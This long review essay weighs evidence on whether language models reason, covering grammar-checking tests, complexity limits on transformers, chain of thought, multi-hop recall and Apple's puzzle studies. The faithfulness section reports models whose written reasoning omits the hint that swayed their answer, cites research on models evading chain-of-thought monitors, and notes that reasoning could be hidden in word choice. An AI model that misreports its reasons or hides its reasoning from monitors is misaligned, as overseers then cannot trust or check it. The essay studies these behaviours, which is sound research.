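A model that has to discover a rule may fail because the examples are ambiguous. That excuse disappears if the prompt states the rules in full. Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, a study published in July 2026, gave models a complete grammar and asked whether it could produce a particular string of symbols. A very small grammar might have these rules:

> S → P Q
> P → R R
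> Q → R T
> R → t5
> T → t9

Starting from S, the first rule gives P Q, the next two give R R R T, and the last two give "t5 t5 t5 t9". No other string is possible, so "t5 t5 t9 t5" is ungrammatical. In larger grammars a symbol can have many expansions, so the model has to search among them. The study used 200 randomly generated grammars with up to about 500 rules of each type, and strings of up to 50 symbols. It is extremely unlikely that any of these grammars had appeared in training.

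The test covered eight models, and random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best with 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 mini with 63.4% and the smaller reasoning model o4-mini with 59.2%. GPT-4.1 scored only 53.9%, largely because it labeled most strings ungrammatical. Two small Gemma models from Google and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did no better than chance. Several models were accurate with small grammars and short strings, but all of them were at or near chance with the largest grammars.

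The chains of thought help explain the decline. On easy problems, models in the GPT-4.1 family often described a correct method and carried it out, breaking the string into parts and finding a rule for each. On harder ones they increasingly guessed, for example from the string's length. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the answers as rule-based or guesses, and the rule-based share peaked at short lengths and then fell quickly. Doubling the length of a string should at least triple the number of steps, but the chains of thought soon stopped growing and then got shorter. OpenAI does not reveal the full chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini, but these also got shorter on long strings, which suggests that those models had started guessing too.

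This is the clearest evidence here of models failing to draw conclusions from information in the prompt. But "lack" is the wrong word for the failure, because a model that finds a correct derivation in an unfamiliar grammar of modest size has applied stated rules to new material. Petty and colleagues point out that the model may have learned the parsing method in training, but people who can do this also had to learn the method. On the behavioural and content-general accounts, models appear to reason in the small cases, and the large cases show how soon that reasoning fails. Most people would also start guessing if they had to check fifty symbols against hundreds of rules, though a careful person with enough paper and time could continue.

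The OpenAI models took the test between 14 April and 1 May 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The test was also easier in one respect, because the ungrammatical strings were random sequences rather than near misses. A transformer can in principle decide any of these cases with a long enough chain of thought, but the models' chains stopped growing at about a tenth of the allowed length, and theory does not explain why.

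## What written intermediate steps add

The claim that a transformer could check any of these grammars with a long enough chain of thought comes from complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Complexity theory also shows that there are limits to what a transformer can do when it answers without writing intermediate steps.

### Why some problems need steps in sequence

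A forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the prompt has ten words or ten thousand, and each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. This suits problems that can be split into parts and worked on in parallel. For example, a machine that receives a thousand votes together can tell in one step whether most of them are yes. Parallel processing is less suited to problems in which each step needs the result of the step before.

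Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey attempts to make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit here is a network of NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY gates, where a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as inputs get longer and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Essentially all the known results place transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps inside TC0, assuming they have a fixed number of layers and store numbers with limited precision.

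TC0 includes multiplying a list of long numbers together, but it probably excludes tracking the ball in a shell game with five cups. Suppose the ball starts under the cup in place 2, and the cups in places 1 and 3 are swapped, then 2 and 5, then 4 and 5, then 1 and 4. Writing down the ball's place after each swap gives 2, 5, 4, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the current swap, so each step is easy, however long the game lasts.

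A network that cannot write down intermediate steps needs a more efficient method than following the swaps one at a time. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement of the cups, so the network can combine all the neighbouring pairs of swaps at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Four swaps take two rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that transformers trained on such rearrangements learn something close to this procedure. But a long enough sequence still needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out.

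A shortcut keeps the number of rounds fixed for three or four cups, but there is probably none for five. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain that tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class that contains TC0. If circuits in TC0 could do it, the two classes would be the same. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it, so the result about cups depends on an unproved assumption. Nobody has even proved that any problem an ordinary program can solve in a reasonable time lies outside TC0.

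The same structure appears in less artificial tasks, such as tracking five people in a story as they trade coins, or working out where the pieces stand after a list of chess moves. Merrill and colleagues also trained small networks to compose rearrangements. Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn the task, but a recurrent network, which processes one item at a time and updates a running summary, learned it with a single layer.

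Binghui Peng and colleagues proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that transformers with several layers cannot solve certain problems in which one fact leads to another. The proof, described in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, applies when the problem has more steps than the network has layers and the network is not too wide for its input. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) summarises the result as an exponential increase in difficulty, which written steps can remove. Peng notes that a larger model can solve larger problems, but there will always be problems too large for it.

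*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer with *d* layers can solve a related problem, deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a network, for any network with at most 2^((*d* − 20)/2) nodes. With 32 layers that is 2^6 = 64 nodes, and with 80 layers it is 2^30, or about a billion. The construction is idealised because some of its attention heads can look ahead in the text, unlike those in chatbots.

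Even so, the figure suggests that the large models Detkov and colleagues tested on networks of 50 to 60 nodes did not fail for lack of depth. Those models often could not name a node two steps away, a far shorter search than the theory allows. It is more likely that training had not taught them to do it.

### From a few layers to any ordinary program

Writing removes the limit on sequence because each new token becomes input to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. The answer depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of *n* tokens:

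| Steps written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best |
| About *n* | Any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the game with five cups |
| Up to some power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. It includes finding a route through a network, solving systems of linear equations and checking a string against a grammar.

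The proof shows how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token, which records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol the machine would read next, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's current position, then uses attention to find the last token written at that position, so it never has to copy out the tape. It can do this in one pass, so a thousand steps of the machine take a thousand tokens.

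*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing circuits. A transformer can evaluate a circuit of any depth by writing down the output of one gate at a time, so the length of the chain depends on the number of gates. In the paper's experiments, small transformers combined a series of rearrangements far more accurately when they wrote down the partial results.

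These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. The positive results use a slightly modified transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that these results do not show that models can learn to use written steps effectively. Haotian Ye, who helped prove an earlier result of this kind, similarly told Quanta that how close a model gets to its theoretical best depends on how developers train it.

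Two later papers show how much this depends on training data. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), networks that answered without writing steps learned a correct method for determining whether nodes are connected if most of the training examples were small enough for the networks' depth, but learned a rule of thumb based on how many connections each node has if most were too large. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a network that can write steps and must follow a chain to its end. Rewarding the network for correct answers alone can teach it to move along the chain one link at a time, but only if the training data contains enough short chains.

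*Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) reports an early test in which GPT-3 read a list of swaps among three cups and had to say where the ball was. GPT-3 either gave only the final position, listed all the positions after reading every swap, or stated the position after each swap as it went along. Stating the position after each swap worked best by a clear margin, which grew with the number of swaps. Tracking three cups is within TC0, so theory did not require GPT-3 to fail without written steps. Listing the same positions at the end worked less well, so it mattered that GPT-3 had each written result available when it read the next swap.

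The steps do not have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews designs that run the same layers repeatedly and pass numbers instead of text from one round to the next. In theory, such a looped transformer can do anything that a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. The computational gain therefore comes from running steps in sequence and keeping their results, and the theory does not require the text to make sense to a reader.

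### What models do without writing

For several years, language models were bad at chaining facts from memory in a single pass, and some of their apparent successes were misleading. A model might correctly answer that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born just because it had often seen her name near that of the country. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. When the models knew the separate facts, the best models combined them 80% of the time if the linking item was a country, but only 5% of the time if it was a year.

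In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced one such success in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Inside the network, they found activity that represented Texas and contributed to the answer. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had used Texas as an intermediate step without writing the word. It had also used a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers cautioned that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

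*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that earlier layers complete one hop before later layers begin the next, and proposes a more "intuition-like" mechanism. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* suggests that later layers often fail to use the linking item because earlier layers represent it in a form that the later ones did not learn to process. Running the same layers again removes this mismatch, which let networks combine facts reliably in the paper's experiments.

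In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle by 2026 to combine facts without writing out intermediate steps, and he chose two test questions. One asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Ryan Greenblatt reports in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this right in all 128 attempts. The other question asked which element's atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead, number 82). Gemini 3 Pro got it right about 80% of the time under the best conditions, and Opus 4.5 never did.

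The difference between the questions fits the theory. To find the sum, a model can recall two facts in parallel and then add them, but to name the element, it also has to use the sum to look something up. Greenblatt found more generally that models were better at adding several recalled numbers than at following a chain with the same number of hops. In his main test, GPT-4 answered only 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones correctly, far below Gemini 3 Pro. No model did much better than chance with four hops.

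Gemini's scores are somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt had to write the start of its answers and mark any response that included reasoning as wrong. If Gemini sometimes reasoned but the software did not return the reasoning text, the scores are too high.

When Greenblatt put the facts into the prompt as tables, one for each hop, the task became much easier. Each hop then required only finding a matching entry, so the task tested whether a model could use the result of one lookup in the next, without recalling the facts from training. With the tables and the question repeated several times, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes at two or three hops and got more than 75% right at four. So far, changing a model's design has not made up for a lack of scale. In *Physics of Language Models*, networks that combined attention with recurrent layers were no more reliable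 at two hops than ordinary transformers of similar size.

*Think Fast* (2026) measures unwritten reasoning more broadly, across 43 sets of tasks. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. By one reader's estimate from the published results, the horizon rose from about 0.9 minutes for GPT-4o to about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The study estimates that the horizon doubles every 373 days, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days.

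Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a summary of the study, compares this with a doubling time of 182 days for models that can write out their reasoning. It concludes that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the 182-day figure comes from software tasks.

Readers raised several objections in an online discussion of the study. Many of the human times are estimates by Claude, not measurements. With measured times only, the doubling time hardly changes, at 349 days, but the range runs from 166 to 1,883 days. Only one set of tasks in the main analysis takes people more than half an hour. The team replied that leaving out any one set did not materially change the trend. Some questions also test recall, so part of the progress could reflect better memory. Redwood Research's *Measuring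 no-CoT math time horizon* has a similar weakness, because Opus 4.5 estimated how long the problems would take a person.

### Cause, description and argument

Models therefore do some reasoning without writing, and theory explains how writing could let them do much more. That leaves three separate questions about the text in an actual chain of thought. Does it cause the answer, so that different text would have led to a different answer? Does it describe what caused the answer? Is it a valid argument, with each step following from earlier ones?

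Whether written steps form a valid argument and whether they caused the answer are separate questions. If a model settles on green for Pim in its first pass and then writes out the facts about Orrin House, the argument is valid but had no effect on the answer. If it instead writes "Orrin House has many windows, so Pim wears green" and copies the last word as its answer, the text caused the answer but is a bad argument. If it writes "I guessed green because it was the only colour mentioned", the text may accurately describe the cause, but it is not a proof.

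Kambhampati's group used mazes to separate the validity of a model's intermediate steps from its success in finding a path. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about half a billion weights from scratch to plan paths through mazes. Some learned from solutions alone, while others also learned from traces of A*, a standard search algorithm. These traces list the squares the algorithm considered, in order. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every line a model wrote.

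Models trained with correct traces solved about half of the new mazes, many more than models trained on solutions alone. But they sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then gave a correct path. Stechly and colleagues then paired each maze in the training data with the trace of a different maze. A model trained on these mismatched traces also solved about half of the new mazes, although its traces were useless as descriptions of a search. On one kind of maze not used in training, it solved roughly ten times as many as the model trained on correct traces.

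Millière and Buckner cite this work as evidence that a chain of thought may not be a reliable sign of reasoning. They point out that when a person writes out a proof, each line is a key part of the input to the next, and that this need not be true of a reasoning model. The maze results show that a trace can help without being valid, since models trained without any traces did much worse. The mismatched traces may have helped by giving the model more passes before its answer, or the network may have used the tokens to store information in a code of its own. To find out, researchers would have to change the tokens while a model is answering.

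*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* reports an experiment of that kind, on multiplying long numbers and finding the best path through a grid of numbers. When the researchers changed an intermediate result in the text, the later steps and the final answer usually changed to match. Models did about as well when the text contained only the intermediate results. In these tasks, the written numbers worked like variables in a program. The models were again small and trained for the purpose, but here their answers clearly depended in part on the content of the text.

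### Dots in place of words

Researchers can also give a model the extra passes without the written content by having it process filler, such as a row of dots, before it answers. The filler is the same whatever the model has computed, so it cannot carry a result from one pass to the next as written steps do. It does give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. In theory, a model with filler is still limited to problems in TC0, but it may solve some that it could not solve without filler.

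In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman tested whether putting dots before the answer helps a model. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero. With the dots, it solved the longest lists they tried almost perfectly, while a network that answered immediately got about two thirds right. But learning to use the dots was difficult, and the network also needed training examples with the intermediate steps written out.

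Ordinary language models of the time did not benefit from filler, but recent ones do. When Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4's scores rose from 17% to 31% and from 5% to 7%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. On a related set of mathematics problems, telling Opus 4.5 that the filler was there to make it forget the question made almost no difference, which suggests that models don't benefit just because they take filler as a hint to try harder.

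So part of the benefit of a chain of thought may not depend on its content. But filler does not always help. In the rule-finding tasks of Zheng and colleagues, meaningless text between the examples and the answer lowered accuracy. Those tasks required a model to compare examples further back in the prompt, and most of the models were older. In Greenblatt's test, filler did not get any model past three hops, where results from one step would need to reach the next.

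### Hints that the text leaves out

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought describes the cause of an answer by supplying a cause themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions, and accuracy dropped by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers. The team read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the pattern.

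Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When the model switched to the hinted option, probably because of the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so lack of space was not the reason for the omission.

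A model's text is therefore poor evidence that nothing else influenced its answer. But even if the model leaves the hint out of its text, the text may still have affected the answer. The hint may have led the model to write a one-sided argument, which in turn led it to the answer.

Another early method directly tests whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. Researchers cut the chain short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. As Melanie Mitchell notes in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, a study that used this method found that larger and more capable models produced "less faithful reasoning" on most tasks. Here, unlike in the tests with hints, "less faithful" means that the models' answers depended less on what they had written, as one would expect if the larger models could already answer the questions without writing. Mitchell wrote her essay in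 the era of GPT-4, and the study's tasks were easy by later standards.

### When the text becomes necessary

If that explanation is right, the text should matter more as problems get harder. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish text that rationalises an answer from text the model needs to compute it. When they made a hint too complicated for the model to use without written steps, the model wrote the steps where a reader could see them.

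METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar test the same year with the kind of hints that Chen and colleagues had used, but the model had to do a calculation to learn which answer the hint favoured. The models almost always wrote the calculation down, and cases of using the hint without showing it nearly disappeared. This makes sense because a model can use a remark about a professor in a single pass, but it can't do a long calculation that way.

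The limits of unwritten reasoning support the same conclusion. A model that scores near chance on four-hop questions from memory, or that without writing can only do tasks that take a human about three minutes, has to record some of its work on longer problems somewhere. It may not do so in plain language. A model could in principle store results in its choice of synonyms, and developers could replace the text with numbers that nobody can read. But when present models write chains of thought on hard problems, it is no longer plausible that the text contributes nothing to their answers.

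Unfaithful text is only limited support for premise 2, the claim that language models lack in-context reasoning. If a model's text is decorative and it still answers a new question correctly, it must have got the answer in its forward passes, and the Wikidata experiment suggests that this need not be recall or a guess. If the text was necessary, the model used the results of earlier steps in later ones. Whether this is reasoning depends on what the steps do. Mismatched maze traces are a reason to doubt that the steps mean what they appear to mean, so a tidy argument is not enough to show how the model got its answer.

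### People's reports of their reasons

People's accounts of their own reasoning have similar faults. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

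In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed the switch, many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

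Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar mismatch between its computation and its explanation when it added 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that one path in the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and that together they gave the correct answer, 95. When they asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

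Psychologists conclude from such experiments that giving reasons after the fact is a separate activity from reasoning and draws on general ideas about why people do things, not that people never reason. Working something out on paper is different, because later steps depend on what is already written. A chain of thought can be an after-the-fact explanation, actual working, or both in the same paragraph, and a reader can't tell which from its style. People have the same problem with one another's essays, although someone who writes a long proof can usually answer questions about any line of it.

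Another limit of the comparison is that most adults can follow a simple written procedure, such as long multiplication, check each line against the rules, and usually fill in any line they skipped. The maze models produced correct paths after traces that broke the rules of the search, and they had no way to notice. If reasoning requires thinkers to take their premises to support their conclusions, this inability counts against the models more than a wrong answer would. If it requires only a general procedure, the process that produced the path needs to work for new mazes, whatever the model wrote along the way.

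## What reasoning failures show

Much of the evidence for premise 2, the claim that language models lack in-context reasoning, consists of mistakes. A typical argument runs like this:

1. A model solves a problem but fails on a version that differs only in ways irrelevant to its logic.
2. Anything that had solved the original by reasoning would also have solved the altered version.
3. So the model did not solve the original by reasoning.

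The conclusion follows if the alterations are irrelevant and reasoners are that consistent, but even then it applies to only one problem. A model may recite the answer to one puzzle and reason about the next. Wu's small network similarly followed the links only when a shortcut didn't work.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Premise 2 is about competence, but a test score measures performance, so a sceptic has to show that a lack of competence best explains the failures.

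### School mathematics with the details changed

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. The researchers, mostly at Apple, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school math word problems, and turned each into a template with replaceable names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each, which gave them 5,000 new questions that required the same steps as the originals. In harder versions, they added conditions that affect the answer, such as a discount on large bills.

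Researchers have also added clauses to math problems that do not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

These are the scores of four of the 25 models, in per cent:

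| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions that matter | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data, which is pattern matching in the sense of interpolating between similar examples. Changing only the names in a problem had little effect on performance, but changing the numbers had more.

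The effect of the new numbers is weaker evidence than it seems. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, scored about 15 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. But a model that gets 82% of questions right, as this one did, will score differently on different sets by chance. The standard deviation expected from chance is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100), or 3.8 points, and they report 3.4. With fifty sets, a 15-point gap between the best and worst is not unusual.

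The original 100 questions are also a small sample, so the baseline score for the supposed drop is uncertain. Desi Ivanova and her co-authors raised this problem in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drop is not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change, and none had more than nine billion weights. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. A model that makes mistakes when multiplying large numbers may still have worked out correctly what to multiply.

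Luck and arithmetic cannot explain why the irrelevant clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 30 points, but some of those clauses may not have been irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a repeat of the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released these questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and judged only 117 of the 945 to be irrelevant. On the unfiltered questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117, it fell by at most two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

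Some of the rejected clauses plainly matter, such as one saying that three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points, not three. Others leave some doubt about what the questioner wants. People usually mention a detail for a reason, so a model that uses it may be interpreting the question sensibly.

But the filter could also have removed the evidence. If GPT-5.5 shares the weakness of the models it was helping to test, it will judge a clause ambiguous exactly when the clause would mislead them. Opus, which also acted as a judge, passed 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still insignificant. Human judges would settle the matter better.

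Ambiguity also does not excuse every mistake in the original study. In the kiwi problem, the small kiwis still count toward the total. Another problem gives the current prices of school supplies that Liam buys and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off the current prices, which is wrong on any sensible reading.

So models from 2024 sometimes used an irrelevant number in a calculation, though less often than the headline figures suggest. Later models seem to do it rarely. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of alteration, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the prompt contained distracting material.

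### Apple's four puzzles

Apple's researchers turned to reasoning models the following year. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The player moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^*n* − 1 moves.
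- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into a gap or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (*n* + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

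The prompt contains all the rules, and a program can check every move. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning model V3. They also tested o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

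On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, most failed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then began to shrink close to the point of collapse, even though the models were mostly well below their length limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. Petty and colleagues saw the same pattern when models checked strings against large grammars. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found the solution late, and past the point of collapse it often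 stuck with an early mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm in the prompt, expecting that following a method would be easier than finding one. For the Tower of Hanoi, the method is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and then move the others on top of it, using the same steps for each smaller stack. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks as without the algorithm.

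They got the same result with Checker Jumping, and argue that this shows a general weakness in executing logical steps. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a blind search, which tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. It gives a model little guidance on which move to make next, so this result adds little to the Tower of Hanoi result, which is harder to dismiss.

### What the replies leave standing

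Apple mistakenly included some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, as Alex Lawsen points out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat for *k* people can bring *n* pairs across only if *k* is at least 4 or *n* is at most 2*k* − 1. With a boat for three, the limit is five pairs, but Apple tested six and more and gave the models zero on these unsolvable puzzles. The revised version of Apple's paper drops these cases, but the failures at three pairs remain.

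A second objection is that the models ran out of room. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the answer alone requires:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi, no model could fit the full answer into 64,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues have removed those cases too. But the models' accuracy collapsed with far fewer disks. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut their answers short because they expect the full answer to be too long. One model wrote that it would stop to avoid going on too long. However, stopping early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves, and these models made wrong moves. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or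 50 of 255.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, make a better objection in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, that small errors compound. They calculate that a model with a 0.9999 probability of getting each move right has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks.

The same reasoning can be applied to the sizes at which models actually failed. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time. If errors were equally likely at every move, its accuracy per move, *p*, would satisfy

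*p*^255 = 0.182, so *p* ≈ 0.9933

With nine disks and 511 moves, the same *p* gives a success rate of about 3%, and a model with that rate would fail 25 attempts in a row about 45% of the time. R1 scored zero at nine disks. An apparently sudden loss of ability may therefore reflect a steady error rate of less than 1% per move, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that R1 also collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. That rules out unlucky sampling, but a model can misjudge a position without any randomness. A steady error rate might also explain why Claude sometimes made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks than with 10, which they found puzzling. If every move carries the same risk of error, when the first mistake happens depends on chance and hardly at all on the length of the puzzle.

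Compounding errors do not explain the failures on River Crossing, where models went wrong by about the fourth move of 11. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. Lawsen notes that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for each move while other puzzles require search. Shojaee and colleagues answer that an 11-move crossing requires little search, and suspect that models had seen few such puzzles in training. If so, the models' success depended on familiarity, as the pattern-matching view predicts.

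Lawsen also objects to making models write out every move. He instead asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, though he ran few trials. Their success is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program appears in many textbooks and a model could have recalled it.

Khan and colleagues object that Apple did not let the models run code. They let OpenAI's o4-mini run code on a less familiar task, River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. The model simulated its first plan in code, dropped it when it failed, and found another that worked. Without code, o4-mini had failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and sometimes labelled that puzzle "logically impossible", though it can be solved. The evidence comes from only a handful of conversations.

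Shojaee and colleagues compare the argument that models should be allowed tools to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand when software can do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. This is a fair defence of the test, but a model that writes a suitable program must work out from the prompt what the problem requires, as GPT-4 did with letter strings in an unfamiliar alphabet. Success with tools also counts directly against premise 3, which holds that tools cannot remove the lack of in-context reasoning.

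Three findings still hold after the replies: reasoning models of early 2025 failed on solvable puzzles whose solutions were short enough to write out, they wrote less as they approached the point of failure, and giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Similar failures occur even when the answer is very short. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports that when a model had to choose between several branches in planning a proof, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing as the number of steps it had to look ahead grew.

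These findings show that language models are unreliable over long or unfamiliar procedures. They would be evidence that the models cannot reason only if a reasoner would avoid the same failures, and Shojaee and colleagues do not report how people do on these puzzles. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake somewhere in writing out 255 moves. A system that divides the work among many calls to a language model has since completed over a million moves without an error, so length itself is not an absolute obstacle.

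### A catalogue of failures

Individual tests like these are open to individual objections, so sceptics also appeal to the sheer number of failures. The review that Marcus cited in February 2026 is the largest collection of them. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, count as a failure any response that departs significantly from expected logic, relevance or fact, and sort the failures into three types:

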